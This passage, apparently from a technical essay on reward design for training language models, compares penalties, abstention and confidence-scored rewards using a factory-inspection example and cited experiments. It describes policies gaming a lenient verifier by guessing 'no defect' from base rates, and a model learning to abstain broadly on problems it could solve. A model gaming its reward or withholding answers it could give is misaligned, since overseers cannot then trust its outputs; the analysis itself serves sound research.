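| A: always "no defect" | 80 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| B: inspects and always answers | 85 | 70 | 25 | −45 |
| B, but abstains instead of saying "defect" | 68 | 65 | 56 | 71 |

At $\lambda=4$, guessing earns nothing, but the best of the three policies never reports a defect. Policy B's "defect" answers are right only 59% of the time, so reporting a defect is worthwhile only if $\lambda$ is below about 1.4. No single penalty both stops the guessing and keeps those reports. This repair suppresses true *unlikely* answers, because a policy is typically less certain of them, whereas the usual objection is that repairs suppress true *likely* answers. Losing those reports may be acceptable if an abstention sends the part to a person.

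The last column shows that the penalty does nothing to prevent prior-driven approval itself. The factory verifier never counts "no defect" as wrong, so policy A incurs no penalty, while policy B incurs one for every defect it reports.

Too high a penalty can also stop a policy from answering questions it could get right. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small Qwen model that was right on 70.1% of grade-school mathematics problems, so answering all of them would break even at a penalty of about 2.3. The model kept answering most problems when the penalty was about 2.9, but when it was about 8.9, the model was answering at most a fifth of them by the end of both runs. It could presumably have solved many of the others with enough certainty to justify answering, so it seems to have learned to abstain in general.

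A softer approach asks the policy to state its confidence $s$ and penalizes the squared error. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, give the formula for one such reward, where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$c-(s-c)^2$$

A policy that is right with probability $p$ and reports that probability as its confidence earns $p^2$ on average. Policy A then earns 0.64 per part and policy B about 0.75, so inspecting adds 0.11 per part, compared with 0.05 under plain accuracy. Guessing from the base rate still earns a positive reward, but a smaller one than under plain accuracy. Unlike the fixed penalty, this reward never makes it better to withhold a "defect" report, because even an uncertain answer has a positive expected reward.

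Luo and colleagues propose a reward that ranks the answers in a batch by stated confidence. It adds points for right answers and subtracts them for wrong ones, with larger amounts for more confident answers. In a batch of four, the amounts are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08, from least to most confident. In their experiments, this reward separated right answers from wrong ones better than the squared-error reward did. The rank-based reward also relies on a verifier that correctly identifies right answers.

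A developer could instead keep the penalty of 4 and increase the reward for correctly reporting a defect. By the arithmetic above, any reward over about 2.8 points would make policy B's reports worthwhile, and always saying "defect" would become worthwhile only once the reward reached 16. Bottman and Oblomkov found a much narrower range of workable rewards in a similar setting. They asked two language models whether programs were correct. Answering "correct" always earned a fixed reward, even for a buggy program, while answering "buggy" earned a larger one only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed.

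When the expected reward for trying to expose a bug was twice the fixed reward, both models still recognized correct programs about as often as before training, 79% and 78% of the time. When it was three times the fixed reward, they recognized 45% and 52% of correct programs after 100 steps and called the rest buggy. Calling a correct program buggy never earned a reward, since no input could make the program fail. Bottman and Oblomkov explain that the same parameters produce every verdict, so training the models strongly toward "buggy" on some programs also makes them more likely to give that answer on others.
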